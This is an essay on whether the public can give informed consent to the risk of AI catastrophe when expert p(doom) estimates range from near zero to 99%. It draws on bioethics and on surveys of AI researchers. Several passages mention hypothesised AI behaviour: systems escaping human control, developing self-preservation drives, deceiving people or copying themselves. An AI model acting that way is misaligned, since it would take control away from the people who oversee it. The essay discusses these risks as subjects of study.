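# Informed consent to AI risk when experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe

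## What informed consent requires, and the argument that AI risk makes it impossible

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after learning and understanding what someone else proposes to do and what the risks are. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol a volunteer in a trial. The idea took its modern form after the Second World War, in documents such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi medical experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed outrage over the US Public Health Service's four-decade syphilis study at Tuskegee. Bioethicists treat consent as a condition of legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it is impermissible to intervene substantially in a capable adult's body without her consent, even when the intervention would help her and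 her doctors recommend it, unless third parties are in severe danger.

Since 2023, several computer scientists have held the companies that build advanced AI to this standard. They believe such systems could escape human control and kill everyone, and they object that nobody asked the people who would die. A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a defined disaster by a given date. People often call it p(doom) when the disaster is extinction or permanent loss of control. Credible estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty. Because the estimates vary so much, even if the companies did ask the public, it is unclear what they could tell people to make their answer informed.

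### The elements of informed consent

Writers on bioethics usually divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history and theory of informed consent, suspect that writers agree on this list more than on anything else in the literature, but they are less satisfied with it as a definition.

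Competence is the ability to perform a particular task. A patient may be competent to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated, dangerous one, or competent to decide one month but not the next. Ability comes in degrees, but hospitals and courts need a yes or no answer, so they set a threshold and treat everyone above it as equally competent.

Disclosure is what the party proposing a risk tells the people who would bear it. It need not include everything. In their encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) limit the duty to disclose to material risks, which they define as the risks a reasonable patient needs to understand to decide among the alternatives.

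Informed consent depends on what the patient understands, which can differ from what the doctor discloses. A physician about to undergo an operation she has often performed could give well-informed consent without being told anything. A patient can also hear every risk and understand none of them. Courts and doctors have nonetheless tended to treat informed consent as only a matter of disclosure. When Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians in 1982 what the term meant to them, only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and 9% mentioned the patient making a choice. In the same survey, 21% of the public said they had no idea what it meant.

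Voluntariness is the substantial absence of control by others. Threats destroy it, and so do subtler influences that engineer the outcome.

Faden and Beauchamp prefer the word authorisation for the last element, because a person can assent without authorising anything. Their example is a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal but does not permit it. Someone who authorises an act uses a right of her own to give another person the right to act, and takes on some of the responsibility for the result. She must also know that she is doing this.

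None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding, and they think many patients and research subjects give true informed consent. In the encyclopedia article, they warn against definitions that are too weak or too strict. If a signature on a form is enough, consent becomes too easy to obtain and the term loses its moral significance, but if consent requires full disclosure and complete understanding, nobody can ever obtain it. Any claim that consent to a particular risk is impossible has to avoid relying on such a strict definition, which would make consent to an appendectomy impossible too.

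### Autonomous authorisation and consent that satisfies the rules

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two different meanings. In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. In the second, which they call effective consent, it is whatever meets an institution's requirements, such as a signature, a witness, a minimum age or a one-day wait.

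A person can authorise something autonomously without giving legally valid consent, and the reverse is also possible. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, aged nineteen, whose identical twin has only one kidney and needs a transplant. Carol has expected this for years, and she agrees to donate a kidney after discussing it at length with the surgeons and her friends. Her parents sue. Her consent was autonomous but not legally valid, because the age of consent to surgery in their state is twenty-one. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even when the actual patient did not.

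Rules of this kind are unavoidable because an institution cannot know what each patient is thinking, and they must take account of more than autonomy, including cost and the welfare of other patients. Faden and Beauchamp still judge them by the standard of autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more genuine authorisations, turns away fewer people who have genuinely authorised (as the law turned away Carol) and lets through fewer who have not. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, challenge the idea that consent to clinical research is valid only when it is an autonomous authorisation, and propose to judge it as a fair transaction between the parties. On a view of that kind, exactly what the consenting person was thinking may matter less.

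### How the demand for consent reached AI

In 2023, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes on the limits of AI control, said in the magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings* that AI companies were "running an experiment on 8 billion people", and that he did not think any of them had consented. Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, drew a similar comparison in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She argues that medical experimenters work under the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, while the firms behind generative AI experiment on whole populations with no formal mechanism for considering harm. Her argument does not depend on any estimate of catastrophe, because the harms she has in mind are present ones, such as invented case citations in legal briefs.

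Yampolskiy objects not only that nobody asked people for their consent, but that they cannot consent to a system nobody can explain or predict. In the same article, he argued that no one can meaningfully explain a model with a trillion parameters, because an accurate explanation would be the model itself, which is beyond human comprehension. If he is right, an AI company has nothing intelligible to disclose.

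Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, gave this complaint its best-known image, Russian roulette. Nautilus had already used the image in the title of *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). In December 2025, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, Russell compared the companies to intruders who enter people's houses and hold a gun to their children's heads "without our permission". In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he told AFP that governments which let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty", according to Bove's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026).

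Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in six carries about a 17% chance of death, and on the podcast Russell said the odds of an AI catastrophe are worse than that even by the developers' own account. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the risk of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, which exceeds 17% only in the upper part of his range. Russian roulette also has known odds, so a person who understood the game could agree to play it, however foolishly. Russell objects that the companies are playing it with other people's lives without asking, while Yampolskiy's objection would remain even if they had asked.

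In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. The cases differ in three ways. The passengers know the probability of disaster, while no reliable estimate exists for a new AI model. The potential benefits of the model are far greater, and so is the potential harm, since it might end eight billion lives. And the driver asks permission, whereas Altman has asked few people or none.

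Häggström thinks that all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is easy to see for the size of the stakes and the failure to ask, but less so for the missing probability. Häggström judges the risk to be in double-digit percentages and puts the burden on developers to show that it is small, but someone who thinks it is far below 1% would not see the lack of a reliable figure as a reason to hold back. For consent, though, the missing figure is the most important difference, because the passengers can refuse sensibly thanks to having a number to weigh against five minutes.

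### Asking eight billion people

People were exposed to risks from activities they had not chosen long before AI. Häggström gives the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Three Manhattan Project physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further research highly desirable. The test went ahead without anyone consulting the rest of the world.

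In 2006 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a problem with seeking informed consent for projects that affect a great many people, and Häggström restates it. If each affected person has a veto, a single refusal is enough to stop a project, so no large project will ever go ahead and the technical progress that has produced so much wealth would end. If people have no veto, some will bear the risk against their will. Hansson considers it inappropriate to call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

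He had other objections to applying the medical concept to engineering. One is that nobody can say precisely who is affected, though that problem largely disappears with a risk of extinction, which affects everyone. Another is more serious here. Medical consent is a response to a finished proposal, but the people affected may want a say in what the alternatives are. If OpenAI had consulted citizens in August 2025, they could have said yes or no to a model that already existed.

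Some legal systems try to avoid this dilemma by giving the veto to a group. Swedish municipalities, for example, may refuse to host a repository for spent nuclear fuel. This protects the town against the state but not a resident whose neighbours outvote her, so by Hansson's standard it is still not informed consent. She also could not move to another town to escape a catastrophe that reached everyone.

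A lay panel is a group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and reach a judgment. Faden and Beauchamp's account of authorisation explains why the panel's approval differs from a person's consent, even when its members are conscientious and well informed. A patient who agrees to surgery gives up a right over her own body and accepts some responsibility for what follows. A panel of a hundred citizens has no such right over other people's lives, so its members can consent for themselves, but their approval does not mean that anyone else has authorised the risk.

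Neither delegating decisions nor appointing proxies closes the gap. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a person may autonomously authorise a physician to decide everything about her treatment. A population could likewise vote to let a panel decide, but Hansson's dilemma would still apply to the people who voted against it. Medicine also lets proxies decide for patients who lack the capacity to do so themselves. Faden and Beauchamp ground that practice in beneficence, the duty to promote the person's good, rather than in respect for her autonomy, so it doesn't justify deciding for adults who could decide for themselves.

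A panel can supply something closer to political legitimacy. Faden and Beauchamp note that classical social contract theories base government on some notion of voluntary and informed consent, and they deliberately keep that usage separate from the medical one. Häggström concludes that the bioethical notion does not suit society-wide engineering. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", by which he means elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who are well informed about it. He adds that we have none of this at present.

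That remedy gives up the individual veto but still requires the people deciding to be informed. Voters or panel members who decide for others need to understand the risk at least as well as a patient who decides only for herself. Disagreement among experts casts doubt on whether they can.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that neither a person nor a panel can meet it runs as follows:

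1. Consent to a risk is informed only if the person knows how probable and how severe it is.
2. No single credible probability of AI catastrophe exists.
3. Being told the range of estimates is not being told the probability.
4. A lay panel cannot judge between the experts and will adopt the framing it hears most.

Therefore neither a person nor a panel can give informed consent to the risk of AI catastrophe.

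Häggström's discussion of acceptable risk shows why premise 1 demands a probability. He would not object to the driver's manoeuvre if its probability of being fatal were 10<sup>-30</sup> instead of 1%, since crossing a street is more dangerous than that. So there must be some probability between the two at which a reasonable passenger changes her answer. For human extinction by AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this threshold a person's Faust parameter, and gives his own as 2%. Below it, he would let AI development continue in the hope that AI would save humanity from other dangers. But a threshold is useful only to someone who can tell whether the risk is above or below it. Estimates run from well under 1% to near certainty, so they fall on both sides of Aaronson's 2%, and he cannot decide from the range alone whether to accept the risk.

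Severity matters in premise 1 because the importance of a small probability depends on the size of the loss. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths. Häggström takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether one may simply multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The person consenting must also know what the probability covers, such as one model release or many. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for each later model and each competitor's model too. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

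Premise 2 separates this case from the usual failures of consent. A surgeon who conceals a known complication rate wrongs the patient, and the remedy is to require disclosure. Here no one knows the probability of catastrophe, so a company that published everything it knew would still not be able to tell people what it is. This could be true in two ways. The experts might agree that the evidence does not settle the question (agnosticism), or they might hold definite, conflicting views (expert disagreement). In the second case, at least some of them are badly wrong, but a layperson cannot tell which.

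Premise 3 rules out the natural reply, which is to disclose the disagreement itself. Suppose one surgeon tells a patient that her chance of dying on the table is one in a thousand, and another tells her it is nine in ten. Both are frank, and she understands each statement. According to the argument, she still does not know her risk. Faden and Beauchamp treat disclosure and understanding as separate elements, which allows for cases like this one, where disclosure is complete but understanding is missing.

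For a single person, those three premises are enough. The argument needs the fourth to cover a panel, because a panel has days of hearings, witnesses to question and members who can argue with one another. It might use these to work out which experts to believe and arrive at its own probability. Premise 4 contains two reasons why it would not, either of which could hold without the other. The first is that laypeople may lack competence in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, because they may be unable to perform the task of judging between specialists. The second is framing, which covers the wording, order, emphasis and comparisons used to present a risk. If panel members end up adopting whichever presentation they heard most often, whoever arranges the hearings largely settles the verdict, and the members' judgment is no longer substantially free of control by others.

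This argument and Hansson's dilemma are independent. People would still have no way to opt out if every expert agreed that the risk was exactly 1%, and giving everyone a veto would still, on the four premises, leave them using it without knowing the odds.

The conclusion that informed consent is impossible also leaves open what anyone should do. Yampolskiy wants a moratorium until someone works out how to build such AI systems safely, if that is possible. Medical practice supports him in one respect, since surgeons do not operate without consent. But under Faden and Beauchamp's definitions, informed refusal requires the same understanding as informed consent. If the spread of risk estimates makes informed consent to AI development impossible, it also makes informed refusal impossible. The case for stopping then rests on the rule that anyone who wants to impose a risk must first get permission.

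## How far expert estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and what the numbers mean

According to premise 2 of the argument, no single credible probability of AI catastrophe exists, and the main evidence for this is the spread of published estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports a range from 99% (Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning). Estimates can differ this much because experts disagree about how likely the same event is or because they have different events in mind. The patient whose two surgeons gave her such different odds should ask whether both meant death on the operating table, since one of them might have meant any complication in the next ten years.

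### What the surveys asked and found

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

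The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier, among 1,321 researchers, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Across the three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, and some answers as high as 100%.

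Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI. It put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, developing weapons or copying themselves.

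In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 0.38%, and AI specialists gave about 3%. Saeri and colleagues cite only the 3%, which they attribute to the tournament's "forecasters", and leave out the superforecasters' estimate, which was about an eighth as high.

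The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and checks their predictions as they come due. In late spring 2026 it asked them for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article about the results, published in Greek by Insider.gr, says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, although the odds remain worryingly high.

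In the most recent survey, in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers for a plausibility rating rather than a probability. The question was how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all.

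| Survey | When asked | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters and domain experts | Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Medians: 0.38% for superforecasters, about 3% for experts |
| AI Impacts, third round | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
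| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers, across three versions of the question | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline in the main version | Median 10%, mean 18.2%, middle half of answers from 1% to 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities, by late 2030, with no new safeguards | Panel mean 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) |
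| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity, within five years | Very plausible 30.4%, somewhat plausible 33.3%, not at all plausible 7.8% |

The spreads in the last column measure different things. The middle half of the AI Impacts answers, from 1% to 25%, shows how far apart individual researchers were. The interval around the Delphi figure shows how precisely the study measured its panel's average. With enough respondents, that interval would be very narrow even if half the panel said 1% and the other half said 42%.

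### The public statements of autumn 2026

Most people heard about these probabilities from individuals rather than surveys. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

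*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no date, in a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of the leading companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called his own figure absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10% within a decade and remarked that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

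Some experts gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, told Scripps that he thinks extinction is the most likely outcome.

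Journalists sometimes changed the claims they reported. The Los Angeles Times article correctly gives Hubinger's deadline as within the next decade, which runs to 2036. But the summary above it says that Anthropic researchers estimate a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". That seems to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, though Coxon had said only that extinction by then was possible. Someone who read only the summary would get the wrong deadline and think that several researchers had made the estimate. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* also begins with extinction "within the decade" before it gives Hubinger's ten years.

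### How much of the spread comes from different questions

The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe is far lower than extinction. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an AI-enabled cyberattack as costly as Katrina would count as a catastrophe. Someone could consistently give a catastrophe in this sense a 20% chance and extinction a 0.38% chance. The threshold also doesn't correspond to a single level of harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts who considered the same risk may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

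AI Impacts uses a much higher threshold for catastrophe than the Delphi study, but its question covers more than extinction. It also includes permanent and severe disempowerment, such as humans surviving under the permanent control of machines. The 2022 tournament's extinction question excluded such outcomes. This difference may explain some of the gap between the tournament's 3% and the later 10%, and the two years of rapid AI progress between the estimates may also have contributed.

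**Deadline.** Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and the tournament's 3% covers seventy-eight, and neither can be converted to the other's period without knowing how the forecaster spreads the risk over time. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance per decade would add up to about 54% between 2026 and 2100, and a 3% chance over seventy-eight years would be only about 0.4% per decade, so Hubinger and the tournament's experts would be further apart than their numbers suggest. But few people who worry about AI think the risk is the same every year. Someone who expects the danger to arrive with the first superhuman systems, and expects those systems soon, might give nearly the same figure for 2036 as for 2100.

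**Regulation.** Williams's 70% applies only if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. Most published estimates state no such condition, so each forecaster has to guess what governments will do. One reader replied to Hanania that some optimistic forecasts surely assume that governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology. Suppose that two forecasters agree completely about the technology, and both put the risk of extinction at 20% without strict regulation and 1% with it. One thinks strict regulation 90% likely, and the other 10%. Their overall estimates will be:

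- 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%
- 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%

Two people who disagree only about when governments will restrict AI may appear in a survey as one fairly relaxed and one alarmed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters who expected early restrictions on AI models pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected late restrictions argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action.

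Estimates can depend heavily on the safeguards experts assume. When Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts in the Delphi study to imagine that organisations had put pragmatic safeguards in place, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

For informed consent, the most important difference between the questions is whether they assume that AI development is permitted. Someone deciding whether to permit it needs to know how dangerous it would be if people like her did so. An unconditional estimate already includes a guess about whether they will. If a forecaster says 3% because he expects the public to refuse, and the public takes the 3% as a reason to agree, his estimate no longer applies.

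*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who choose to attend an event on extinction are probably more worried than most. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the audience.

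Palisade admits that its interviews have a similar problem. It approached people through its own contacts, members of safety teams are overrepresented, and people with something to say were more likely to accept. AI Impacts drew a much broader sample, but believes the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues where it recruited. It is hard to guess whether those researchers would raise or lower the median, since they know the newest systems best but are also paid by the companies that build them.

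Small changes in wording can move forecasts about AI by decades. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was even larger in the previous round, at more than 69 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain why the forecasts differ.

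Different wordings changed the answers about extinction much less. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that four wordings gave similar results. In the latest round, the mean was 18.3% for the main question and 18.2% across all three versions, so wording explains little of the spread within her surveys. But when other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. These results are compatible because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more often about deepfakes. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

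### What remains when the question is the same

These differences explain much of the gap between the headline estimates, but they cannot explain the spread among people who answered the same question in the same survey. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Some of them were probably making different assumptions about regulation, or about what counts as disempowerment, but those assumptions would have to account for a 25-fold difference. The survey's average also depends on which kind is reported, since the median is 10% but a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up to 18%.

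Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. He wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain technical ideas. The answers formed two clusters. People in the first thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, that humans could switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it, and they wanted researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously.

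These disagreements about how AI will work lead directly to different probabilities of catastrophe. Anyone who believes that an off switch will always work has little reason to fear losing control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave the off-switch statement an average of 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics. Safety researchers also agreed less than academics (1.86 compared with 3.18) that artificial general intelligence, which Field defines as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to worry about.

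Field also found that the least worried experts tended to know the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost anything. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of the idea, which conflicts with his own table.) He concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help. That may be so, but people who are already worried about AI also have more reason to read about it, which could explain the correlation. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and they knew slightly less than the other respondents about mainstream machine learning.

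If sceptics doubt the risk mainly because they don't know the arguments, hearing them at length should make them more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds the most.

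Neither side moved much towards the other. The researchers also calculated how far answers to the most informative questions should narrow the gap of twenty percentage points, and one of the best questions would narrow it by only about one point. So the participants understood each other's beliefs and largely agreed about what evidence would matter, but did not expect the next few years' evidence to bring them together. The study was small and its participants were chosen because they disagreed, so we cannot infer from it how the average AI researcher would respond. It is still the best evidence that long discussion does not remove the disagreement.

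The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer horizon. For the next thousand years, and for a broader set of harms that included extinction, steep declines in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many sceptics, then, did not regard AI as harmless. The two groups differed mainly over how soon and how suddenly something terrible could happen, so they disagreed about the speed of progress as much as about safety.

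Experts also disagree about how fast AI will advance, even on questions that don't involve catastrophe. In another of the institute's surveys, in 2025, a quarter of experts thought there was at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

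In the terms of the previous section, this looks more like expert disagreement than agnosticism. Some researchers hold definite, opposing views about how advanced AI will behave, even after hearing the other side. But many individual estimates also involve a good deal of agnosticism. Hinton, for example, gave his 10% estimate while saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. A layperson who compares it with LeCun's near zero might mistakenly think she is choosing between two confident answers.

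### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the estimates are unusable because there is no sound method for producing them. In a 2024 essay that recirculated in October 2026, they argue that there are three ways to arrive at a probability and that none works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash because it has records of millions of similar drivers. No such records exist for AI, because no species has yet built a machine more intelligent than itself. Another way is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use an asteroid's orbit to work out whether it will hit the Earth. No theory of that kind exists for AI systems that nobody has built. Forecasters therefore rely on judgment, considering the arguments and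 choosing a number that reflects how strongly they believe the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing such a feeling as a percentage makes it look far more precise than it is.

Judgment can still be useful if the person has a good forecasting record, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute recruits superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record on ordinary questions, such as elections, is little evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a type of disaster a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. In a hundred independent cases, there would be about three disasters if the first were right and most likely none if the second were. It would take a long series of cases to show which forecaster was better, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast. If humanity survives to 2100, that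 will not refute someone who put the risk of extinction at 10%, because they also gave survival a 90% chance.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious ones. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed its extinction question, and cited critics who say that speculation about the far future draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

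The researchers who produce the numbers concede part of this. AI Impacts warns that even experts may misjudge an unprecedented risk and that readers should treat the figures with caution. Saeri and colleagues say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The dispute is therefore over whether a summary of expert belief helps someone who has to decide.

One reply is that the answers are stable. Grace points out that several wordings produced similar results, which counts against the idea that researchers simply say whatever comes into their heads. But people can answer consistently, and agree with one another, and still be wrong. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme case of agreement. It reports how 241 AI language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median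 answer was 10%, and the models differed much less than human experts do. As the paper points out, these are not 241 independent judgments. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably includes many of the human estimates described here.

Forecasters can be tested on questions that will be settled soon, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. If a forecaster keeps underestimating how fast AI improves, we have some reason to discount her view of what it will do by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement* shows that this reason is weak at present, because the best questions its participants could find would close only a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. It also shows that these forecasts are connected to evidence, because both sides could say in advance which events would change their minds and by how much.

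I think the strongest argument for writing down an estimate of the risk is that governments rely on one even when they don't. When a government decides whether to let a company train a more powerful model, it acts as though the risk were either low enough to accept or too high. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people challenge it.

 

The spread also matters less for some decisions than for others. Another reader of Hanania's post argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify much the same policy, which is to try to make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Someone who would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of extinction can already say no, as long as she rejects LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero, because even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is nearly 4,000 times higher than her limit. For Aaronson, whose threshold is 2%, the decision depends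 on which experts he believes. In the latest AI Impacts survey, more than half of the researchers gave a figure above 2%, and at least a quarter gave one below it.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different practical lesson, that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks, so that the choice doesn't depend on whose estimate is right. Their view supports premise 2, since it denies that anyone has a credible probability. But it also reduces what an honest company would have to tell the public. If the estimates carry no information, the company could say that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, which most people would understand, and it would not have to explain why one expert says 0.38% and another 99%. Those who defend the estimates have to ask more of the public. On their view, the disagreement between the experts is part of the evidence, so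 people would have to understand what the experts disagree about.

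## Which risks must be disclosed under medical law and research ethics

Premise 1 of the argument holds that informed consent to a risk requires knowing how probable and how severe it is. Patients rarely know that much, so the rules on what doctors must disclose are a good test of whether the premise demands too much. Judges have been deciding which risks a doctor must mention for about seventy years. Some have asked what a responsible body of doctors would tell the patient, some what a reasonable patient would want to know, and a few what the particular patient would want to know.

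### What doctors would say

In August 1954, a patient with depression named Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy, which causes convulsions by passing an electric current through the brain, at Friern Hospital in England. According to the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *The Montgomery case*, the doctor used neither a muscle relaxant nor physical restraints, despite a known but small risk of broken bones. Nobody told Bolam about the risk before he signed the consent form. The convulsions injured him, and he sued. In 1957 the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical practitioners accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital.

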